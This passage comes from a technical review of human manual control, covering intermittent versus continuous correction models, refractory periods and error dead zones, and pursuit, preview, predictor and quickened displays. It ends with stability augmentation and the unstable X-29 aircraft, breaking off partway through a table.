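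Later researchers applied the same ideas to reaching and pointing, and changed the treatment of noise. In the classical theory, noise doesn't depend on the controller's actions, so an engineer can design the filter and the gains separately. Todorov (2005) points out in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* that noise in human movement and vision does depend on the person's actions. The spread of a muscle's force grows in proportion to the force, and visual position estimates get worse with distance from the point of gaze. Kleinman and Baron had scaled their noise to the average size of each signal, but still designed the filter and the gains separately as a plausible approximation.

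In Todorov's version, the noise changes with the signal from moment to moment, so the estimator and controller can no longer be designed separately. A more forceful command makes the future less certain. In the formula for the best gains, this noise adds a term beside the penalty on effort, so the best controller moves more gently even without that penalty. This partly answers the complaint about invented costs, because researchers can measure how noise grows with force but can only infer a dislike of fast movement.

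This makes the gains and the filter harder to calculate. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) explains that each gain depends on the filter at later moments, and each filter setting depends on the gains at earlier ones. Todorov's method alternates between them, improving the gains for a fixed filter and then the filter for fixed gains, until neither changes. His version also adds noise to the estimate. Without this noise, the model would predict that a person who stared long enough at a stationary object in the corner of the eye would eventually know its position exactly, which people never do.

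In all these versions, the operator can revise the command continuously. In intermittent control models, the operator still has an internal model but makes corrections only at separate moments.

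## How often a person can correct an error

A tracking test suggests that people can't always revise a joystick movement immediately. A person uses a joystick to follow a target that jumps to the right and then, a fifth of a second later, back to the left. Both jumps are equally easy to see, but the person takes longer to respond to the second.

Psychologists call the interval during which this happens the psychological refractory period. To measure it, an experimenter varies the gap between the jumps and records the reaction time to each. With a long gap, the two reaction times are about the same. The refractory period is the gap below which the second reaction time becomes longer than the first. The jumps have to be unpredictable in direction and timing, because a person who expects the second one can prepare for it.

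The usual explanation is a queue. A person takes in what has happened, chooses and plans a response, and carries it out. If the planning stage can handle only one response at a time, planning the response to the second jump has to wait until the first plan is finished. Suppose the normal reaction time is 0.2 seconds and the refractory period is 0.3 seconds. If the second jump comes 0.1 seconds after the first, the response to it is delayed by 0.2 seconds, so the person responds 0.4 seconds after the second jump. In a strict queue, every 10 milliseconds taken off the gap between the jumps adds 10 milliseconds to the second reaction time.

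Kenneth Craik and Margaret Vince studied this effect in the 1940s. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2013) reports that Vince found extra delays of 200 to 500 milliseconds, and that the two concluded people make separate corrections two to three times per second. Craik thought the same thing happens in continuous tracking, where it is hard to see because people can usually predict what they need to do and join the movements smoothly. In *Measuring the Refractory Period in a visual-manual pursuit task* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and Loram, 2011), ten people moved a dot directly with a joystick. Their average refractory period was 0.284 seconds, which would allow about 3.5 corrections per second.

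### How intermittent control works

Intermittent control turns Craik's idea into a model that engineers can simulate. Loram, van de Kamp and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Motor System Need Intermittent Control?*, describe a version that keeps the estimator and predictor of the optimal control model but uses their results only at certain moments:

1. The person watches the display and keeps a running estimate of the machine's state.
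2. An internal model predicts how the state should develop under the correction that is already running.
3. If the estimate and the prediction differ by more than a threshold, the difference triggers a new correction, but only after a minimum time has passed since the last one. This minimum is called the open-loop interval.
4. The person samples the current estimate, and the internal model generates a new stick movement from it.
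5. The movement runs without new feedback until the next trigger, when the person samples again.

*Intermittent control as a model of mouse movements* (2021) shows in a diagram that the person observes continuously but uses those observations only intermittently. The stick can keep moving between corrections, because the internal model can generate the same changing movement that a continuous controller would make. If nothing unexpected happens, the two movements are identical, so a smooth recording is not evidence against intermittent control.

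In *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, a person instead makes a correction when prediction errors, added up over time, reach a threshold. In an example of following a target with a mouse, the total grows each second by 20 times the current error, and the threshold is one. A steady error of one unit therefore triggers a correction after 0.05 seconds, while a steady error of a tenth of a unit takes half a second.

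Some older models used a clock instead, so that the person sampled the error at fixed intervals regardless of its size. Wolpert, Miall and colleagues (1992), in *Evidence for an Error Deadzone in Compensatory Tracking*, reject this because the rate of corrections changes with the size of the movements and with the delay in the display. A free-running clock also fails to explain the double-step test, because the response to the first jump would have to wait for the next tick, just as the response to the second does. With an event trigger, the first jump starts a correction at once if the person has been idle, and only the response to the second has to wait. A more recent theory includes a clock with intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds, which its proponents link to tremor, but van de Kamp and colleagues point out that this is a different and much faster process.

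### The lag from a 0.3-second interval

If a person can take a new sample only every 0.3 seconds, an error waits between 0 and 0.3 seconds for the next sample, depending on when it appears. For errors that appear at random times, the average wait is 0.15 seconds. Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017) also count the effective delay as half the open-loop interval in *Visuo-manual tracking*.

Suppose nerves and muscles add a fixed 0.1 seconds and the loop otherwise behaves like an integrator with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second. The fixed delay adds a lag of 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 67 degrees. The average wait of 0.15 seconds adds another 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, and cuts the margin to 33 degrees. To keep a margin of 45 degrees, the person would have to hold the crossover frequency at or below 3.1 radians per second, compared with 7.9 without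 the wait.

Sampling also limits the frequencies a controller can follow, however short the lag. The controller needs at least two samples per cycle, so one that samples every 0.3 seconds can't follow waves faster than about 1.7 cycles per second. Loram and colleagues use this argument to explain why people's stick movements stop following an unpredictable disturbance at about 1 to 2 cycles per second.

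In one experiment, 11 people stabilized an unstable element, either by holding a joystick or by tapping it. Tapping allows corrections only at separate moments. People who tried to control the element closely settled at about two taps per second, and their responses had much the same bandwidth as when they held the stick. Separate corrections are therefore enough for this task, although people who hold the stick may control it in some other way.

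### Whether the refractory period depends on the machine

Most double-step experiments had used discrete movements, in which the person can rest after each response. In a 2013 study, van de Kamp and colleagues tested whether the refractory period also appears when a person must control a machine continuously. Thirteen people aged 22 to 34 used a joystick to make one dot on an oscilloscope follow another. The controlled element was a pure gain, an integrator, a double integrator, or an unstable second-order element that toppled about as fast as a standing adult would.

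The target jumped left or right, then jumped again after one of eight gaps. Reaction times are hard to read from the joystick movements in continuous control because one response runs into the next. The researchers therefore fitted a linear model to each recording and shifted the time of each jump separately until the model matched best. The size of the shift gave the reaction time. When the second jump reversed the first, the results were:

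| Controlled element | First reaction time | Extra delay at the shortest gaps, from a fitted line | Longest gap with a delayed response | Next gap tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gain | 0.18 s | 0.16 s | 0.25 s | 0.30 s |
| Integrator | 0.23 s | 0.20 s | 0.35 s | 0.50 s |
| Double integrator | 0.29 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s | 0.65 s |
| Unstable second-order | 0.27 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s | 0.65 s |

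The refractory period roughly doubles between the pure gain and the double integrator, which requires lead, so it isn't a fixed property of the nervous system. The exact figures are less certain. The boundary for the integrator, for example, could lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.5 seconds, because the researchers tested no gaps in between. The participants also had less than ten minutes of practice, far less than the pilots in the classic tracking experiments, and practice may shorten the period.

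Instability made no difference, but the unstable element was mild, and errors took about 0.64 seconds to double. The experiment does not show whether people sample more often when an error doubles in 0.15 seconds.

When the second jump went in the same direction as the first, people showed a refractory period only with the pure gain. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest that reversing a movement requires a new plan, while extending it only requires braking later. They admit that their method may have missed a small delay. If they are right, people can extend a correction at any time and have to wait only to reverse it, so a strict limit of two or three corrections per second is too simple.

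The extra delays are also only about half to two-thirds as long as the refractory period, whereas a strict queue would make them equal to it. The researchers explain this by supposing that people also trigger corrections themselves as errors build up. With this addition, the intermittent model can produce almost any relation between gap and delay, from the full effect of a queue to none, so the size of the effect is weak evidence for the model. But a linear controller with a constant delay would show no effect, so *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (2014) treats the result as evidence against continuous control.

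*Interfacing sensory input with motor output* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2013) found a similar delay in whole-body movement. Eight people swayed forwards and backwards to make a marker on their head follow a target, and the refractory period was about 0.5 seconds.

### Whether irregular sampling explains the remnant

The optimal control model adds noise to account for the remnant. Gollee and colleagues tested whether irregular sampling could produce the remnant instead. Twelve people controlled an integrator and an unstable second-order element while a sum of 100 sine waves disturbed the element they were controlling. With the unstable element, they followed three instructions: keep the dot near the centre, keep it still wherever it was, or wait as long as possible before intervening.

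The researchers compared a continuous controller without noise, the same controller with fitted noise, and an intermittent controller without noise. The percentages show the total power of each model's stick movements relative to that of the recorded ones:

| Element and instruction | Continuous, no noise | Continuous, fitted noise | Intermittent, no noise | Typical interval between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
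| Integrator, near centre | 48% | 97% | 77% | 0.30–0.35 s |
| Second-order, near centre | 36% | 99% | 85% | 0.55–0.60 s |
| Second-order, keep still | 35% | 98% | 88% | 0.8–1.0 s |
| Second-order, wait | 8% | 95% | 88% | 1.8–2.2 s |

The noise model scores highest, but Gollee and colleagues note that a good fit was inevitable because they could set the noise separately at 100 frequencies. The intermittent model achieved most of that fit with only three trigger settings (two thresholds and a sampling delay), although the researchers also retuned its controller. The intervals for the first two tasks are close to the refractory periods in the double-step experiment, which used a different method.

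However, a model can match the power of a person's movements without predicting when the person moves. The table shows that irregular sampling can produce about the right amount of remnant, but other processes might do the same. The last task is also weak evidence about ordinary tracking, because people were instructed to leave gaps between their corrections.

The fitted noise provides a better argument. Levison and colleagues had found that the noise grows with the displayed signal and otherwise stays much the same from task to task. In this study, even after allowing for the size of the signal, the noise changed up to tenfold at some frequencies when only the instruction changed. Fixed sensory or motor noise can't explain the change, because the participants' eyes and muscles were the same throughout, but a decision to tolerate larger errors could. Levison and colleagues' account allows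 for this, since they meant the noise to stand for several sources, including irregular sampling.

### The case for continuous control

A continuous controller with a delay can also produce much of the jerkiness that first suggested intermittent control. In *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues, 2019), eight people pressed with their index fingers to make a cursor follow a target that moved smoothly in slow circles. The cursor sped up and slowed down about twice a second.

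Their explanation starts with small random errors in the force of the fingers, which contain many frequencies. Corrections add most to the errors whose period is twice the delay, because they arrive half a cycle late. The strongest rhythm should therefore have a frequency of

1 / (2 × total delay)

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this is 1.7 cycles per second. The researchers then delayed the cursor by a further 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, which should lower the rhythm to 1.25 and 1.0. They measured about 1.4 and 1.0. (The crossover model puts the strongest amplification nearer five delays, because its corrections build up over time, while here the correction is a delayed copy of the error.)

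In a second experiment, the researchers shook the cursor at 1 to 5 cycles per second. Without an added delay, people's corrections amplified a shake of 2 cycles per second. With an added 0.2-second delay, their corrections reduced that shake but amplified shakes of 1 and 3 cycles per second, as the theory predicts. The muscles were not the limit, since people could press in time with a metronome at up to 5 cycles per second with little loss of force.

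These results rule out a fixed clock as the source of the rhythm, but an event-triggered controller might also slow down if the person waits to see the result of one correction before starting the next. The theory also fits the measurements of Turner and colleagues less well. From the rhythm they measured without an added delay, it predicts 0.94 cycles per second when 0.3 seconds of delay is added, well above the measured 0.61. The cursor was also almost still at times, which Turner and colleagues compare to the move-and-wait strategy people use when delays are long. People may therefore correct more intermittently as the delay grows.

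Continuous and intermittent models can fit the same recordings. In *Is intermittent control the source of the non-linear oscillatory component* (Loram, Gollee and colleagues, 2022), 14 people were strapped to a motorized board that moved like a standing body, and balanced it with their leg muscles. On a combined measure of fit, a continuous model with prediction scored 83 per cent and an intermittent model scored 84, although the intermittent model needed little or no noise. The muscle signal swung about once a second, and the frequency of these swings followed the resonance of the whole loop from trial to trial, not the model's sampling rate. The visible swings therefore don't show how often a person samples, even if control is intermittent.

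### Error dead zones and how to tell the explanations apart

People would also move in separate steps if they had a dead zone, a range of small errors that they ignored. Craik had thought this explanation unlikely because people can see errors much smaller than the ones they leave uncorrected. A refractory period and a dead zone can produce similar recordings, so Wolpert and colleagues devised a test to distinguish them.

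Two experienced men tracked on a compensatory display with an artificial dead zone, meaning that the screen showed the dot exactly on target whenever the true error was smaller than a set limit. If a person already ignores errors of up to 6 pixels, hiding errors of 3 pixels should make no difference. Tracking should get worse only once the artificial dead zone is larger than the person's own dead zone.

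A refractory period alone should give a different result, because the person would correct any visible error, however small, once the period ended. Even a narrow artificial zone would then hide some errors that the person would otherwise have corrected, so tracking should get worse immediately.

In both men, the average error stayed level at first and then rose. The turning point was between 4 and 10 pixels, or 1.3 to 3.3 millimetres on the screen, and was higher for faster targets. A rhesus monkey showed the same pattern. When one of the men was tested, his dead zone was larger than the smallest distance he could see, even at the longest viewing distance, so poor eyesight was not the cause. The man with the larger dead zones tracked more accurately, so ignoring small errors may be a sensible strategy.

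The evidence for a turning point is weaker than it looks. The formula that Wolpert and colleagues fitted gives an average error of about 27 pixels in the standard task. A person with no dead zone would have spent little time within 3 pixels of the target, so hiding errors that small would have raised the average only slightly. The researchers showed that a level line followed by a slope fitted better than a single straight line, but a curve that rises slowly at first would probably also fit better. They don't claim that the dead zone is the only cause of intermittent tracking.

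Each experiment rules out something different:

| Explanation | Two large jumps in quick succession | Small errors hidden | Display delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | No extra delay for the second | Tracking gets worse immediately | Same rhythm |
| Refractory period | Second response late | Tracking gets worse immediately | Rhythm may slow |
| Error dead zone | No extra delay for the second | No effect at first | Rhythm may slow |
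| Continuous, with delay and noise | No extra delay for the second | Tracking gets worse immediately | Rhythm slows by a predictable amount |
| Observed | Second response late, mainly for reversals | No measurable effect at first | Rhythm slows |

None of the four explanations fits every result by itself. Event-driven intermittent control can fit them all because it has both a minimum interval and a threshold, but being able to adjust both also makes it harder to refute. The strongest evidence for it is the late second response to a double step, which adding noise to a linear continuous controller doesn't reproduce.

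### What the dispute changes in a bandwidth estimate

The dispute has little effect on predictions for steady tracking. An effective time delay fitted to a tracking record already includes any average wait between samples, so adding another 0.15 seconds would count the wait twice. The measured crossover frequency and phase margin also stay the same, as does the rule that feedback barely reduces disturbances with periods shorter than about ten delays.

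An engineer cannot convert a refractory period directly into a bandwidth. If a person could make a correction only every 0.35 seconds, the figure for an integrator, an error would wait an average of 0.175 seconds for the next correction. But McRuer and Krendel's fitted delay for a first-order unstable element was only 0.13 seconds in total. Training and anticipation may account for the difference, but a pause of 0.35 seconds before every correction is hard to reconcile with their measurement.

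Intermittent control matters more when sudden events follow each other closely. People controlling a double integrator responded to the first jump after 0.29 seconds, but the fitted line gives a response time of about 0.54 seconds for an almost immediate reversal. An error that doubles every 0.35 seconds would grow to 1.8 times its size in 0.29 seconds and 2.9 times in 0.54 seconds. A test with single, well-separated failures would not show this difference.

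A clearer display should reduce the remnant if it comes mainly from visual noise, but may help little if it comes from irregular sampling. In that case, the operator's instructions and tolerance for error matter more.

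## How displays of the target and the future extend control

A person who sees only the error cannot act until an error appears. The correction takes effect at least one effective time delay later, and by then the target has moved. More frequent or better-planned corrections still come after the error. To act earlier, the person needs to know how the target is about to move.

McRuer and Krendel describe a person with this knowledge as a controller with two channels. One channel is the familiar response to the error, Ype. The other, Ypi, responds directly to the target and is called feedforward. If I is the target's movement, D a disturbance added to the output, and Yc the controlled element, the error is

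E = [(1 − Yc·Ypi)·I − D] / (1 + Yc·Ype)

If Ypi equals 1/Yc, the inverse of the controlled element, the target causes no error. For an integrator, this means setting the stick so that the dot moves at the target's speed. Feedforward does not appear in the denominator, so it does not reduce phase margin. Only feedback can reduce the error caused by the disturbance.

### Pursuit displays

A pursuit display shows the target and the controlled output separately. The person can therefore see the target's speed directly and no longer has to work out whether an error comes from the target or the machine. But the display shows only where the target is now, so the person still has to extrapolate.

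People can anticipate a target's motion over short intervals. When the controlled system was a pure gain and the target moved unpredictably at frequencies below 4 radians per second, the measured feedforward was close to the exact inverse of the system. It fitted a predictor that extrapolated 0.2 seconds ahead from the target's position and speed. The analysis assumed that people barely used feedback, which is reasonable only because the task was easy and the errors were small.

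The benefit of a pursuit display depends on the machine. In the experiments that McRuer and Krendel compare, the pursuit display was clearly better for a pure gain when the target moved at 1 to 10 radians per second. For an integrator, the two displays gave similar errors, and in one experiment people made almost no use of feedforward although they could see the target. The few results for a double integrator slightly favour the pursuit display, which also required less stick movement.

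A pursuit display has to leave room for the target's largest movement, which can make small errors hard to see. It also has no advantage when the only task is to hold a machine steady against gusts, because the target doesn't move.

### Preview of the path

A preview display also shows where the target will go next, as a windscreen shows a driver the road ahead, so the person no longer has to extrapolate the target's movement. The preview time is how many seconds of the future path the display shows.

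Suppose a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds controls an integrator to follow a target that swings smoothly 50 millimetres to either side every 4 seconds. Feedback with a phase margin of 45 degrees leaves an error of up to 21 millimetres, or 42 per cent of the target's movement.

On a pursuit display, the person can also match the target's speed, but 0.2 seconds late. Yc·Ypi is then exp(−jωτ), and the magnitude of 1 − Yc·Ypi is 2·sin(ωτ/2), or 0.31. Feedback reduces this to 42 per cent of its value, leaving an error of 13 per cent of the target's movement, or 6.6 millimetres.

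With at least 0.2 seconds of preview, the person can see how fast the target will be moving 0.2 seconds from now. That speed is exactly right when the hand responds, so the tracking lag disappears even though the person's delay remains.

If a gust now pushes the dot back and forth every 4 seconds, the person cannot see it coming:

| What the person sees | Error left from the target | Error left from the disturbance |
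|---|---|---|
| Error only | 42% | 42% |
| Present target | 13% | 42% |
| Target at least 0.2 s ahead | 0% | 42% |

If the gust repeats every second, feedback still more than doubles the error it causes, with or without preview.

van der El, Pool and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Preview on Human Control Behavior in Tracking Tasks*, tested this difference with twelve people. They compared a pursuit display with one that showed a full second of preview, using a pure gain, an integrator and a double integrator, with independent signals for the target and the disturbance.

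Preview substantially reduced the error from the target without requiring more stick movement, but did not significantly change the error from the disturbance. When one person controlled an integrator with the pursuit display, feedback amplified the error from both the target and the disturbance in a band of frequencies. Preview removed this amplification for the target but not for the disturbance.

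### The near and far viewpoints

People might use a visible path in many ways. In the model that van der El and colleagues fitted, they use two points on it:

C = H·{Ye·[Kf·exp(jωτf)·I / (1 + jωTf) − M] + Kn·jω·exp(jωτn)·I}

C is the stick movement, M is the machine's output, and H is the person's delay and muscle dynamics. The person smooths the target's path at the far viewpoint, τf seconds ahead, with a time constant Tf and gives it a weight Kf. The difference between the result and the machine's present position is the error to correct. The person's response to this error, Ye, supplies the same lag, gain or lead as on a compensatory display, in line with the crossover law. The person also moves the stick in proportion to the target's speed at the near viewpoint, τn seconds ahead, which helps with the fast movements that the smoothing removes.

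Aiming at a future point works even if the person doesn't know the inverse of the machine's dynamics. An integrator loop with crossover frequency ωc follows a steadily moving target 1/ωc seconds late. If the person aims at where the target will be 1/ωc seconds from now, the dot stays level with the target. At a crossover frequency of 1.7 radians per second, the aim point must be about 0.6 seconds ahead. Smoothing adds lag, so it moves the best aim point further ahead.

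One person's fitted values show how much preview helps. For the integrator and a target wave of 1 radian per second, the model gives an error of 46 per cent of the target's movement without preview and 11 per cent with it. For a disturbance at the same frequency, the error rises from 47 per cent without preview to 57 per cent with it, because this person used a lower feedback gain with preview. The group as a whole showed no such drop in feedback gain for the integrator.

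The evidence for the far viewpoint is stronger than the evidence for the near one. In simulations, the near response reduced the error only a little but required much more stick movement, and people differed in whether they seemed to use it. The fit also gave the near response a small gain in cases where there was no sign of it in the measured frequency response. A visible drawback of the smoothing is that people cut the corners of the path.

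### How much preview is enough

A second experiment, *Effects of Preview Time in Manual Tracking Tasks* (van der El, Padmos and colleagues, 2018), tested eight people with eight preview times from 0 to 2 seconds. Beforehand, the researchers calculated how someone who wanted only to minimize the error would use each preview time, taking that person's delay, muscle dynamics and lead from earlier data.

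| | Integrator | Double integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted preview time beyond which more brings no benefit | 0.6 s | 1.15 s |
| Range in which the measured error levelled off | 0.5–0.75 s | 1–1.66 s |

When the preview was shorter than this, people aimed at the farthest visible point, as predicted. When it was longer, most of them kept the far viewpoint at roughly the same distance and ignored the rest of the path. On the double integrator, they tracked less accurately than the model predicted, and the error rose slightly when the preview grew from 1.66 to 2 seconds. The extra path may have distracted them, but with eight participants the rise could also be due to chance.

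These preview times are not universal. A person with a higher feedback gain needs less preview, as the 1/ωc rule suggests, and earlier studies found limits between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds. The worked example needed only 0.2 seconds because its hypothetical operator knew the machine's inverse. The model also predicts that a strong near response reduces the preview needed, but people seemed to use the near viewpoint only when they could see more than about 0.5 seconds ahead with the integrator, or 0.75 seconds with the double integrator.

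In *How humans use preview information in manual control*, van der El (2018) tested whether the results apply to driving by changing the laboratory task step by step into steering a car along a winding road. People responded to the far viewpoint throughout, but there was less evidence that they responded to the near one as the task became more realistic. The fitted models suggest that drivers minimize the angle between the car's heading and a single aim point on the road. When fog hides this point, drivers must aim closer, and they follow the road less accurately.

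### Predictor displays

A predictor display marks the machine's future position instead of the target's. A computer calculates where the machine will be a set time from now, using a model of the machine and an assumption about how the person will move the stick, for example that they will hold it still. The person no longer has to imagine where the machine's present speed and acceleration will take it.

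Some cockpit displays draw the planned flight path as a tunnel and add a predictor mark for the aircraft's future position. Grunwald, in *Improved tunnel display for curved trajectory following*, had eight pilots fly a simulated transport aircraft down eight curved approaches. At longer prediction times, they flew better when the mark had a moving reference window than they did with the original display. The benefit of a predictor therefore depends partly on what the pilot can compare the mark with.

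Predictors are especially attractive for remote control, where the operator sees the result of each stick movement late. Suppose an operator uses a stick to set the speed of an underwater vehicle. Commands reach the vehicle immediately, but the picture the operator sees is one second old. The computer takes the vehicle's position in the picture, adds the distance it should have moved under the last second's commands, and draws a mark at the result. The mark responds to the stick immediately, and if the computer's model of the vehicle is right, the operator can steer the mark as if the picture were live.

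If a current of 0.1 metres per second pushes the vehicle but the model leaves it out, the vehicle sits 0.1 metres downstream of the goal even when the operator keeps the mark exactly on it. Steadier control of the mark does not correct this error. The old picture shows that the vehicle is off the goal, so the designer should keep it visible beside the mark.

An error in the model's gain has a different effect. If the vehicle moves only 0.8 metres for every metre in the model, the operator moves the mark 1 metre to the goal in less than a second and centres the stick. Over the next second, as the picture catches up, the mark slides back 0.2 metres with the stick still centred. The operator may mistake this for a disturbance. A second correction reduces the error to 0.04 metres, but each correction takes another second.

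With an unstable machine, small errors in the starting position also grow during the prediction. Bhan, Quawas and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs*, give a bound on how much a predictor can magnify errors in the measured state and the record of past commands. The bound grows exponentially with the delay. In their simulation, a remote robot arm with six joints and a delay of 0.2 seconds followed its planned movement even though the measurements were noisy and arrived only at intervals. A neural network made each prediction in about 1 millisecond, compared with about 25 milliseconds for a standard numerical method.

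The simulation showed that a computer can predict a complicated machine's behavior fast enough for a live display. Because an automatic controller moved the arm, it did not test whether a person would steer well with such a display. When delays are long, the usual alternative is to let the remote machine make the fast corrections.

### Quickening

A quickened display adds the error's rate of change to the error itself, so the person sees

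e + T·de/dt

where T is a time the designer chooses. For a double integrator, the response of the displayed signal to the stick is K·(1 + Ts)/s². At frequencies well above 1/T radians per second, this behaves like an integrator. The person can respond in proportion to what the display shows and no longer has to supply lead, which should also shorten the effective time delay.

A simple predictor uses the same sum, because a machine at position x with speed v will be at x + T·v after T seconds if its speed stays constant. A predictor display usually also shows the present position, but a quickened display shows only the sum, which can be zero when the error is not. If T is 1 second and the true error starts at 10 millimetres, an operator who holds the displayed signal at zero still has an error of 1 millimetre after 2.3 seconds.

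If the designer uses the machine's own speed, v, instead of the error's rate of change, the error may never disappear. The display then shows the target's distance ahead of the machine minus T·v. If T is one second and the machine is following a target at 20 millimetres per second, the display shows zero when the machine is 20 millimetres behind. The operator appears to be tracking perfectly and has no reason to catch up.

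A conventional flight director, a cockpit instrument that shows the pilot which way to steer, raises a similar problem. Theunissen and Mulder point out in *Pilot-in-the-Loop Studies into Manual Control Strategies with Perspective Flightpath Displays* that such a command display requires compensatory control. A perspective view of the flight path shows the aircraft's actual situation and allows other strategies. A quickened display may therefore make the immediate task easier but leave the operator less able to notice errors in the calculation behind it.

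### From correcting errors to memorized control

People can also learn to anticipate a target without a display of its future. McRuer and Krendel describe a progression they call the successive organizations of perception. It starts with compensatory control, in which the person responds only to the error, like a driver in dense fog who follows the line at the edge of the road. In pursuit control, the person also responds to the target and to the feel of their own movements. In precognitive control, the person recognizes a situation and releases a memorized movement, as a practised driver does when overtaking. People can also revert to an earlier stage, as in McRuer and Krendel's example of a very drunk driver who edges along the kerb.

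The clearest evidence for memorized control comes from targets that move in a regular wave. In one demonstration, the target, the error and the output all disappeared from view, and the person kept producing a very similar wave, though shifted in time. People do this best at moderate speeds. Below about 0.1 cycles per second, the rhythm is too slow to use, and they correct the error instead. Above about 2 cycles per second, they reproduce the wave only roughly and usually make it too small.

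A target can be predictable without being perfectly regular. A pilot coming in to land on a ship, for example, could learn to anticipate the roll of the deck, because the swells vary in size and timing but keep a recognizable rhythm. By McRuer and Krendel's rule of thumb, people find random movement within a band of frequencies predictable if the width of the band is less than half its centre frequency, and unpredictable if it is more than 0.8 times the centre frequency.

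Feedforward control requires a person to anticipate the target and to know which stick movement will produce the right output. Seyyed Mousavi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Characteristics That Make Linear Time-Invariant Dynamic Systems Difficult for Humans to Control*, studied how people learn the second of these. Each of 55 people practised with one of five simulated machines in 40 one-minute trials over a week. The target swung from side to side, speeding up from rest to 0.5 cycles per second. The display had no preview, but the target moved the same way in every trial.

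The average error fell by at least 42 per cent in every group between the first five trials and the last five. The researchers fitted a feedback and a feedforward response to each trial, and the feedforward response came closer to the machine's inverse with practice. People improved mainly by learning how far ahead of the target to move the stick, and less by learning how far to move it.

Two of the machines responded equally strongly at every frequency, but one first moved the wrong way when the person moved the stick, which added phase lag. People tracked worse with this machine and learned its inverse less accurately. A more complicated machine with no more lag was not necessarily harder to control.

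The experiment doesn't show that people learned an inverse they could use for any target. They tracked the same target 40 times, so they could have memorized stick movements that happened to match the inverse for that target. A few final trials with a new target would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Perspective on Compensatory, Pursuit and Preview Manual Control*, also point out that linear models average the strategies an experienced person may use, so someone who alternates between memorized movements and corrections could look like someone who does a little of both all the time.

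Memorized control works only while the world and the machine behave as expected. After a driver starts to overtake, the other car may accelerate or change its position in the lane, and the driver needs to be watching to notice. The machine can also change. According to McRuer and Krendel, when a pure gain suddenly became a double integrator, people detected the change and started to correct within about a second, but oscillations of 6 to 20 seconds were not uncommon while they adapted.

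McRuer and Krendel advise pilots of unstable machines to check the error often enough to catch a divergence in time. This limits how long a pilot can safely carry out a memorized movement. If errors double every 0.35 seconds, an error left uncorrected for two seconds grows about 50-fold.

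## How to reshape a machine so that a person can control it

Practice shortens a person's delay and better displays help them anticipate, but some machines are still too unstable, or need too much lead, for even an expert to control. An engineer can then change the controlled element by putting an automatic controller between the stick and the machine.

The alternative is to train people to cope with the machine's faults. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), a pilot describes an older fighter that pilots had to roll with the rudder, keeping the stick centred, when its wings met the air at a steep angle. Pilots knew this technique, but when the speaker flew the fighter operationally, the type had a loss-of-control accident about every two months. A technique like this has to work every time, even when the pilot is under attack or short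 of time.

Engineers should usually make the machine behave like an integrator, K/s, so that the stick commands a rate. *The Feel System is an Extension of Both the Vehicle and Neuromuscular* (Bachelder and Aponso, 2021) reports an experiment with four kinds of controlled element. Only the rate-command element made the combined gain of person and machine fall with frequency about as steeply as the crossover law predicts.

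### How an inner loop changes the response

Suppose a spacecraft turns without damping. If m is its angle and u is the signal to its thrusters, then d²m/dt² = K·u, a double integrator. A gyroscope measures how fast the craft is turning, and a computer subtracts a multiple of this rate from the stick signal, c:

u = c − k·dm/dt

Substituting this into the first equation gives the response to the stick:

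m/c = K / [s(s + Kk)]

At frequencies well below Kk radians per second, this is close to 1/(k·s), an integrator. If the pilot holds the stick to one side, the craft now turns at a steady rate instead of faster and faster. With Kk at 10 radians per second and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the response lags a pure integrator by 17 degrees at crossover, compared with 90 degrees for the original double integrator.

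The computer can also feed back the angle, so that u = h·(c − m) − k·dm/dt. The response becomes K·h/(s² + K·k·s + K·h), which is close to one for slow stick movements. The stick then sets the angle itself, and the craft holds it.

An unstable aircraft needs more feedback. A simple equation for its pitch angle is d²m/dt² = λ²·m + K·u, where u is now the position of the control surfaces. Let the stick command a pitch rate, and let the computer respond to both the rate error and its running total:

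u = a·(c − dm/dt) + b·∫(c − dm/dt) dt

m/c = K·(a·s + b) / {s·[s² + K·a·s + (K·b − λ²)]}

The divergence disappears if K·a is positive and K·b is greater than λ². For a λ of 6 per second, K·b must exceed 36. With K·b at 100 and K·a at 16, the pilot controls an integrator with about 15 degrees of extra lag at 3 radians per second. This assumes that the sensors and surfaces respond instantly, which real ones do not.

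Stability augmentation, as in the first example, adds automatic feedback to the pilot's command. A simple damper opposes every rotation, including one the pilot wants, so the pilot has to move the stick further. Command augmentation treats the stick signal as a goal, such as a pitch rate, and acts on the difference between the goal and the measured motion. McRuer and Krendel list both as ways of giving a pilot K/s dynamics in pitch or roll.

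In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick is connected to the main control surfaces only electronically, through computers. Such an aircraft need not be unstable. Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked at Honeywell, gives the Airbus A320 airliner as an example of a stable one.

### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, for which Honeywell supplied the control hardware and software. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers accepted this because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds drag. They wanted only a slight instability at supersonic speeds, but lift moves forward when an aircraft slows to subsonic speeds, which made the instability severe.

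Stein gives the aircraft's divergence rate as up to 6 per second, which corresponds to a doubling time of 0.12 seconds, and compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. A pilot would also have to supply lead. McRuer and Krendel's operator had a delay of about 0.20 seconds with an element of this type. With that delay, the λτ bound limits the divergence rate λ to 5 per second. If people lose control at about two-thirds of the bound, as they do in the critical task, the practical limit is nearer 3.3 per second.

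The aircraft was not always so unstable. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rebuilt detailed NASA models of it for three flight conditions:

| Flight condition | Divergence rate | Doubling time | Phase margin of the automatic loop |
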